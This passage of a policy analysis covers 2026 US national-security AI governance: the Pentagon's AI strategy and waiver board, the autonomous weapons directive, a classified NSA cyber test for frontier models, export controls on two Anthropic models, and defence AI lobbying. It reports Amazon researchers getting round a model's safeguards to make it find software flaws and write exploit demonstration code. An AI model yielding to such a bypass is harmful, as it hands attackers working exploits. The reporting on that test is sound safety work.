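The Pentagon had begun to change its approach five months before NSPM-11. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) to make the department an "AI-first" force. Under the strategy, the department aims to give soldiers the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. Hegseth also told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which could mean how well an AI system follows its users' intentions or how well different offices agree.

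The strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any "non-statutory" requirement, meaning one not set by Congress in law. The memorandum does not require a written risk finding, a time limit, consultation with privacy officials or a public count of waivers. When the board began, NSM-25 was still in force, and a board under the Secretary could not lawfully waive the President's own framework. NSPM-11 removed that obstacle. The board cannot waive NSPM-11's testing requirement either, but that requirement is so general that a violation would be hard to show.

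Hegseth argues that delay is also dangerous. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called obstacles to testing, contracting and data sharing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". That is a reasonable description of a form that takes months and protects nobody, but a poor one of a test that would have found a fault. The strategy gives the board no criteria for telling the two apart. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the blockers that the strategy aims to remove.

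Under the strategy, the department's AI office reports every month to the Deputy Secretary on how fast projects deploy, and tracks how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. The strategy doesn't require a count of failures or harm, and none of the reports has to be public.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The 2024 framework left weapons to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing.

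The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does, as the think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. An office that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must get it through a demanding review by senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt. The 2023 version added a working group to support these reviews, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The directive is public, but the department doesn't have to publish review outcomes. Because the directive is department policy, not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board could, on a plain reading of its powers, waive parts of it.

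The directive does not apply to cyber weapons. The claim that other rules cover exempt systems is probably weakest here, because the state laws' exclusion also matters most for cyber operations. The 2024 framework classed self-spreading malicious software as a high-impact use, but it is no longer in force. Classified rules may well cover cyber weapons, but the only public rules that now apply are NSPM-11's general requirements.

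Targeting software is harder to classify, because a program that combines sensor data and suggests targets to a human officer is not obviously a weapon, even if the officer nearly always accepts its recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The framework's condition on casualty estimates had covered part of this problem.

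NSPM-11 gave Hegseth until September 3, 2026, to update the directive. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought that was enough time for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions.

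There is no public sign of a new version as of early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have finished one without announcing it. The 2024 NDAA requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they should learn of a new version even if the public does not.

The Pentagon is meanwhile expanding its use of the weapons that the directive governs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by October 1, 2027. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the Secretary can delegate the authorities already available.

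### The case for the change and the objections

NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed AI adoption and for dependence on single suppliers, while rivals deployed military AI with little regard for oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the signing adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", presumably a reference to its provisions on bias and discrimination.

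The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit. Twelve practices for each high-impact use is a lot of work, and an intelligence analyst stuck with an outdated model may miss something important. But the framework also told agencies to weigh a system's benefits, and let them waive practices that impeded critical operations. The complaint about suppliers is weaker, because NSM-25 did not call for dependence on them and directed officials to make it easier for new companies to compete. The dependence was real, however. Anthropic was until recently the only AI company with approval for classified military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

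Four days after NSPM-11 was signed, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum promises to respect constitutional rights but gives agencies no framework for doing so. The memorandum does lack one, so the objection will stand unless the governance policy supplies it. EPIC also criticised the references to the privacy of "American citizens", because many noncitizens have constitutional and privacy protections. The wording probably has little legal effect, because a presidential memorandum can't take those protections away, but an agency could write its procedures with only citizens in mind.

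Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) rates the wording more favorably, ranking it among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any American AI policy. That seems generous, since the memorandum doesn't define censorship or ideological bias, and its ban on unlawful surveillance mostly repeats existing law. The article agrees with EPIC on enforcement, finding no dedicated oversight body or reporting requirement behind the commitments.

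Some former officials see less of a break. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, finds more continuity than change, above all in the principle that human commanders remain responsible. Shanahan also saw no dramatic break. They are right about the principles, but NSPM-11 drops the assessments, inventories and waiver reports that gave the 2024 framework its practical value. Horowitz also doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy that relies so heavily on officials holding themselves to account.

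Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should write the main safeguards into law, including the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. Congress has already required the Pentagon, in the 2026 NDAA, to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the 2027 act with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI that stress human judgment. The same text urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it would do little to slow adoption. If these rules become law, however, a later president could not rescind them by memorandum, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive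 them.

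## Secret government testing of frontier models

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave defence officials a say over companies' civilian models as well as their own systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, got the main role in deciding which commercial models are good enough at hacking that the government wants to see them before release. Both the test and the qualifying score are classified. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, and the company shut both down for all its customers.

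### From a compute threshold to a classified test

The 2023 reporting duty used a public numerical threshold, so a company knew in advance whether a model would be covered, and outsiders could make a fair guess. After Trump revoked that duty, federal testing depended on companies' consent. On May 5, 2026, the administration announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, had voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to EY.

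Trump signed the new order on June 2. Section 3, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process with five steps:

1. Within 60 days, three officials design a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They are the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). They consult White House officials and the Commerce Secretary.
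2. The NSA's director, after consulting several other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

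The developer can decline every step. The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. It also sets out no response if a model proves alarmingly good at hacking. The 30 days are counted to the model's release to the partners, not to the public, so a developer that follows the whole process could wait longer than a month before public release.

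| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Performance on a classified cyber benchmark |
| Who can move the line | Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of Defense and others | The NSA's director, after consulting others |
| What the developer does | Must report its training, security and test results | May offer the model for review |
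| Dangers tested | Biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and others | Hacking |
| When the developer can know | Before training | Once there is a model to test |

A capability test is in some ways better than a compute threshold. It measures danger directly, and the techniques Pistillo and Villalobos described for getting more capability out of less training compute would not lower a model's score. But it covers only one kind of danger, and nobody outside the process can check whether the government applies the cutoff consistently.

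The order also reverses the two departments' roles, since a Pentagon agency now sets the threshold and Commerce is only consulted on the process. As an intelligence agency, the NSA has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws, so it is not a neutral examiner. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure, but leaves those limits to a later framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider in a position to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first, and that the government's standards institute, NIST, publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have the advantage of taking no money from AI developers, but they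 work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be better placed to find a technical mistake than to resist the department that pays them.

### The draft Trump refused to sign

Trump was supposed to sign the order on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington.

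The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The final order is nearly identical. The only substantial change to the review is a shorter window, up to 30 days instead of up to 90. Both versions include the classified benchmark, the NSA's role and the statement that no licence is required.

Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Unnamed sources supply the rest:

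- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).
- Semafor reported that the three men persuaded the White House to call the order off, with sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. OpenAI supported the order.
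- Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a mandatory one, slow American companies down and help China.
- Politico, as Gizmodo relayed it, also carried a duller explanation, which was that the top chief executives could not come to the ceremony.

Influence on the postponement is close to documented. Several outlets report the calls, and Trump's public reason for the delay matches part of what Sacks reportedly argued, but the evidence is anonymous testimony rather than records. The case is weaker for the cut from 90 days to 30. Labs that took part would ship later than those that did not, so industry had an obvious reason to want a shorter window, but no public source names the person who asked for it.

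None of this shows defence lobbying. The people reported to have pressed Trump were technology executives and an adviser who shared their worries, and their intervention did not change the NSA's role. Who gave the NSA that role is not public. Anthropic later said it had worked with the government, including national security agencies, for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, but it did not say which provisions it had sought.

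Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

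On June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

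Kahn (2026) reported that the directive's legal basis was the Commerce Department's national security export powers, but the exact provision is not public. It probably comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose regulations let the department send a particular company a letter requiring it to get a licence. The same rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". That would explain why the directive applied inside Anthropic's own offices.

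The directive was an unusual use of export controls, which for AI had mostly concerned chips. A foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server does not receive its weights, so Anthropic might have argued in court that nothing had left the country, but it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

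The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the finding. Another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the flaw, comes from anonymous sources.

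Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases, because no company can make a model impossible to trick. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statute and a transparent process for doing so. More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to relent. The signers cited international competition and the need to patch vulnerable networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*). The second argument is more interesting, because a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders.

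The government lifted the order in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of either model, including deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

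The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security weaknesses, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic's own list of commitments also included expanded pre-release access for officials to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside the government's testers, and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing and research.

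Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). His explanation is too vague for another company to work out what would have avoided the order. Anthropic also had a dispute with the Pentagon over a contract earlier in the year, but the public accounts of the June order do not link it to that dispute.

### The August framework and the exclusion of open models

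The voluntary framework that the June order called for was finished by early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials presented the final version to selected companies on August 4 but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working partly from memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

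Public knowledge of the framework therefore comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report on its contents, says that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, without clearly defining the last two terms. It is unclear how this definition fits with the NSA's classified threshold. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes this limit to cover the developer's own staff. If so, the review would briefly restrict a company's internal use of its model, which no American compute rule has done.

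The word "closed-source" excludes open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The June order did not require this exclusion, since it refers to AI models in general. The exclusion comes from the framework, which the public cannot read. The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

One argument for the exclusion is that the open models that worry Washington most are Chinese, and the framework was the wrong tool for them. Moonshot and Alibaba would not have sent their models to the NSA. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy described the framework as a way for companies to cooperate before release, and said that limits on using Chinese models are a separate fight. Another argument is about competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution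 thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese rivals, and Tech Brew suggested that the administration wants more American open models.

The first argument explains why the framework can't cover Chinese developers, but not why it leaves out American ones, who could volunteer as OpenAI does. Testing before release also matters more for open models than for closed ones. When officials objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could withdraw it within hours and add a new safeguard, but nobody can do that once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights.

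The competition argument is harder to assess. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exclusion could help Chinese open models, because they avoid a review that closed American models undergo. Some in the industry worry instead that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Both effects depend on how voluntary the review is. If companies could ignore it without consequences, exempting open models would do very little for their developers.

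The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The exclusion also affects the military, because NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, encourages agencies to use both open-source and commercial models. An agency could adopt an open model that the NSA never reviewed, although the memorandum would still require the agency to test it.

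Nvidia, which sells the chips that both kinds of model run on, is the company most often mentioned in connection with the exclusion. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff attended the August meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Lutnick and Trump the week before. Nvidia's access and motive make its influence plausible, but no public record shows what Huang asked for regarding the exclusion.

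### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also describes it as de facto licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but with mandatory implications.

Executive Order 14409 is not by itself a licensing scheme, because it does not require companies to get permission before they act or give any authority the power to refuse it. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, criticised the order for still leaving companies free to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

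But the no-licence clause limits only section 3 of the order, and a later section preserves all existing agency powers. These include export control, which the Commerce Department used in June to require Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models. The requirement lasted 18 days and in practice took both models off the market. A company deciding whether to skip the voluntary review now has to consider that the government can do this again. Companies with federal contracts may have a further reason to take part, because the review could become an unofficial requirement for them, according to TechTarget (2026).

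The evidence for a standing regime is still thin. It consists of one order against one company, which the government issued after release and withdrew in under three weeks. Lutnick's reported conditions did not include early access to future models, and Anthropic presented its promise of such access partly as a continuation of existing work. There is no public sign that the government has punished anyone for declining a review.

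The arrangement is closer to a veto without published criteria than to licensing, and it can be worse for a company. Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, but still lost the right to serve foreigners three days after release. Under a licence, Anthropic would at least have known what it had to show and had something to rely on afterwards.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. The June order supports their warning. Signing the executive order did not prevent this, because the framework did not yet exist and Commerce acted under a different law.

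The government has done least to answer the criticism about secrecy. The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched flaws or working attack methods, and publishing it would give them to criminals and foreign spies. Publication could also reveal which techniques the NSA knows about and which it considers difficult. Developers might train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless, or tune a model to fall just short of a published threshold.

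These reasons justify withholding the test questions and, a little less strongly, the threshold, but not the rest of the framework, which the White House itself treats as unclassified. An attacker learns nothing useful from how long a review lasts, how a company becomes a trusted partner, who can see a submitted model, or how a developer can challenge a finding. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that an official defended withholding the framework by saying that unclassified material need not be "broadcast" to everyone. That is true, but it doesn't explain how publishing the framework would harm security.

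The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October. Representative Lori Trahan wants to move oversight to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as her FRONTIER Act would do. The administration could address much of the objection without a new law by publishing the procedure and keeping the test secret. The 2023 order worked roughly this way, since anyone could read the rule while companies sent their reports to the government.

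## Who lobbies on defence AI and how it can be traced

The Pentagon, its contractors, the frontier AI laboratories, the chipmakers and the groups that want tighter limits on China all press Congress and the White House over the rules on military AI, often against one another. Disclosures required by law show roughly what the companies spend and which bills they lobby on, but seldom what they ask for.

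### Where the interests conflict

Every year the Pentagon sends Congress legislative proposals for the NDAA, the annual defence policy act, and publishes many of them with draft text and a justification. Federal agencies don't register as lobbyists, so these proposals are the best record of what the department wants, though they leave out what officials tell committee staff in private. Congress doesn't always grant the requests. In the late 2010s the Pentagon repeatedly asked it to exempt unclassified military tactics from FOIA, and Congress left the exemption out of the final acts.

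Contractors mostly want money for their programmes and easier procurement rules. In its lobbying report for July to September 2025, Palantir (2025) listed the defence policy and spending bills in connection with Army intelligence, battlefield awareness, space command and Air Force data analysis. Anduril (2026), which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, listed autonomous systems, rocket motors, acquisition policy and rules on arms exports. Newer contractors compete with established arms makers for the same budget. Palantir has backed a trade group that wants to cut regulation and overhaul the Pentagon, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*.

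The frontier laboratories want to sell to the Pentagon, but some also want a say in how it uses their models. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" (Anthropic, 2026). DOW is the Department of War, and an acceptable use policy lists the uses a supplier forbids. Such a policy puts a laboratory at odds with a military customer that doesn't want one, and potentially with contractors that build on its models and don't want to lose access.

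Nvidia wants to sell more chips abroad, while advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation want to stop the best ones from reaching China. Anthropic has publicly sided with those groups, although Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Both sides say their policy serves national security, so it is hard to tell from a company's use of that argument which rule it wants.

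### One lobbying report, line by line

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that lobbies the federal government with its own staff must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on this, and then report every three months. The report that Nvidia (2026) filed on April 20, 2026 is typical:

- **Who is lobbying (lines 1 and 7).** Nvidia is both the registrant and the client, so the report covers its in-house operation. Outside firms file their own.
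- **Period (line 8).** January 1 to March 31, 2026.
- **Spending (line 13).** $1,290,000 for everything. Filers round to the nearest $10,000 and don't have to divide the total by bill or subject.
- **Accounting method (line 14).** Method C, which uses the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of the disclosure act's.
- **General subject (line 15).** Trade, energy, labour and antitrust, the computer industry, and defence, each on its own page.
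- **Specific issues (line 16).** The trade page names three bills on chips and access to computing, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, as well as the 2027 NDAA and the export control regulations. The defence page has only "semiconductor design & fabrication, and artificial intelligence", and a note that no specific legislation was pending.
- **Who they contacted (line 17).** For trade, both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and three White House offices, among them the National Security Council. For defence, both houses and the Pentagon.
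- **Lobbyists (line 18).** Five people, four of them with past government jobs. One worked until October 2023 for Representative Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House committee that oversees export controls.
- **Foreign interests (line 19).** None.

Nvidia listed the NDAA on the trade page of its lobbying report, so anyone who searched only the defence pages would miss its lobbying on the main defence bill. A bigger gap is that the reports have no line for whether a company supports or opposes a bill, or what wording it wants. Nvidia's and Anthropic's reports for the same quarter both name the AI OVERWATCH Act in neutral terms, so a reader who knew only the two reports could not tell that the companies disagree about chip exports.

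Filers can choose whether to state a position. Palantir (2023) wrote "Support funding for commercial software" on a page about drug trafficking, but only "Regulation of AI" under another heading in the same report. Shield AI, which makes software that flies military aircraft, reported $350,000 in lobbying spending for April to June 2026 without naming a bill or topic, according to Legis1 (2026), a service that summarises filings.

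Under the law, a conversation with a serving officer counts as a lobbying contact only if the officer is a general or admiral, but a colonel or Navy captain often runs the programme that a contractor wants to influence. Line 17 covers only contacts by registered lobbyists, so a chief executive's call to the President does not have to appear there. The calls before Trump postponed the May 2026 order on model testing, and Jensen Huang's meetings with Trump, would therefore not necessarily appear in any filing.

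That may also explain an oddity in Anthropic's reports. The company listed Pentagon procurement as an issue in the first two quarters of 2026, but neither its first-quarter report nor Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the Pentagon among the bodies its lobbyists contacted. Executives and lawyers could have handled the talks with the Pentagon, or the lobbyists could have taken the matter to Congress and the White House.

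### What the companies spent

The table gives each company's own reported spending on federal lobbying. Palantir's total from four reports, which appear to cover 2025, comes from Congress.wiki. Nvidia's 2025 total comes from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, and the two laboratories' 2025 totals come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). For 2026, Palantir's figures come from Legis1 (2026), OpenAI's first-quarter figure from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the other companies' second-quarter figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

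| Company | All of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | About $6.0 million | $1.98 million | $2.08 million |
| Nvidia | $4.97 million | $1.29 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Anduril reported $460,000 for April to June 2026, less than a quarter of Palantir's figure.

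None of these sums is for defence alone. Anthropic's second-quarter report, for example, also covers health care, jobs and children's safety online. Nvidia's figures aren't strictly comparable with those of Anthropic, Palantir and Anduril because Nvidia uses the tax definition of lobbying, which includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public but covers fewer federal officials.

Adding up totals from different filings can count the same money twice. A U.S. Senate (2026) record shows that one outside firm reported $80,000 from Palantir for the second quarter of 2026. According to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, an organisation's total is meant to include what it pays its lobbying firms, so Palantir's own figure should already include that fee.

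POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a watchdog group, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, up 23 per cent on the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own figures for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the outside firms' fees to the companies' figures, which would probably explain the difference. Its growth rate is still useful, but its total isn't comparable with the figures above.

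The companies' lobbying spending has grown. Nvidia spent only $640,000 in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Still, the four companies' 2025 totals come to about a third of one per cent of the $5.33 billion that LegiList counts for all federal lobbying that year, while Meta alone spent over $26 million.

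Lobbying spending is also a poor guide to success. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) noted that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other large technology companies. A chief executive's access to the President may reduce a company's need for lobbyists.

### Hiring between government and industry

Lobbying reports give a partial record of who has moved from government to industry. One of Anthropic's lobbyists worked at the Pentagon from May 2024 to January 2025, and then for Representative Derek Tran, who sits on the House Armed Services Committee, until January 2026. If the space for a lobbyist's past posts is blank, that is little evidence that the lobbyist never worked in government, because filers have to give past posts only the first time they list someone. Palantir's 2023 report lists one lobbyist's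 former Senate job on one page and leaves the space blank on three others.

Palantir has hired from both parties. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who chaired the House committee on competition with China, runs its defence business. In June 2026, as Democrats' prospects improved, Shaw (2026) reported in *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree* that the company had hired Mark Begich, a former Democratic senator, and lobbyists close to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House. Begich's registration covers defence and technology but lists no specific issue (Legis1, 2026).

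Many of the jobs that former officials take with defence companies never appear in lobbying reports. Former senator Jon Tester said in November 2026 that he had an advisory agreement with Palantir, according to EconoTimes' *Jon Tester Says He Has Palantir Advisory Deal* (2026). Tester chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the defence budget until January 2025. Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office, but they may advise a company on how to lobby. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that more than 1,700 senior and procurement officials who had recently left the Pentagon were working for 14 large contractors in 2019. Most of them would not have been lobbyists.

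People also move from industry into government. In June 2025, the Army made senior executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on technology. David Sacks and his venture firm kept stakes in more than 400 AI-related investments while he helped direct AI policy at the White House, according to Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* (2026).

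Some of this movement between industry and government is justified, because few people understand both frontier models and military procurement, and the Pentagon would buy badly if it refused to hire any of them. A career history shows that someone had access and perhaps a motive, but not what they asked for or got.

### Public comments and campaign money

Public comments are often more informative than lobbying reports, because companies have to argue for a position in them. Anthropic's lobbying reports list docket BIS-2025-0001, the Commerce Department's file on a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports by country, but don't give the company's position. Its public comment on the rule, from April 2025, supported the limits and asked for some to be tightened. Two weeks later, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

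The companies' direct campaign contributions are small. A political action committee (PAC) collects employees' donations and passes them to candidates. The Employees of Palantir Technologies Inc. PAC (2026) spent $42,324 from January to July 2026, and Anduril's PAC spent $27,551 in the first half of 2025, according to ProPublica's *Anduril Industries, Inc. Political Action Committee (Anduril Pac)*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that Anthropic set up its own PAC in April 2026.

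The recipients of contributions are more informative than the amounts. A Palantir contribution report lists $5,000 each to Representatives Tom Cole and Ken Calvert in September 2025. Cole chaired the House committee that writes spending bills, and Calvert chaired its defence subcommittee. This suggests the company wanted to stay on good terms with the people who control its customer's budget, but companies in every industry do this.

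Super PACs, which can raise unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates, matter much more. The backers of one, Leading the Future, include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. An affiliate ran an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, for having worked at Palantir, according to CNN's *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms*. Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. That is more than six times what the company spent on lobbying in all of 2025.

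These groups mostly fight over civilian AI rules. Their money could also affect military exemptions, because the same legislators write both. However, none of these records connects a donation to an exemption.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Advisory commissions give companies a more direct role because their executives can help write the recommendations. Huang, for example, sits on President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. The best-documented case in defence AI is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in the 2019 NDAA and which operated until October 2021.

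Senior members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. The vice-chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy defence secretary who sat on the board of the arms maker Raytheon. The members also included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google's cloud business. Others came from universities, research institutes and government.

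CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and firms linked to him had made dozens of investments in AI companies while he was chair. It found no sign that he had broken ethics rules, which allowed members to keep outside interests. Congress had wanted members who knew the industry, and the people chosen also had financial interests in it.

In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. It wanted federal funding for civilian AI research to double every year to reach $32 billion in 2026. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, called for better testing of military AI, and recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China. The report included draft legislation, which makes the commission's requests unusually easy to compare with later laws.

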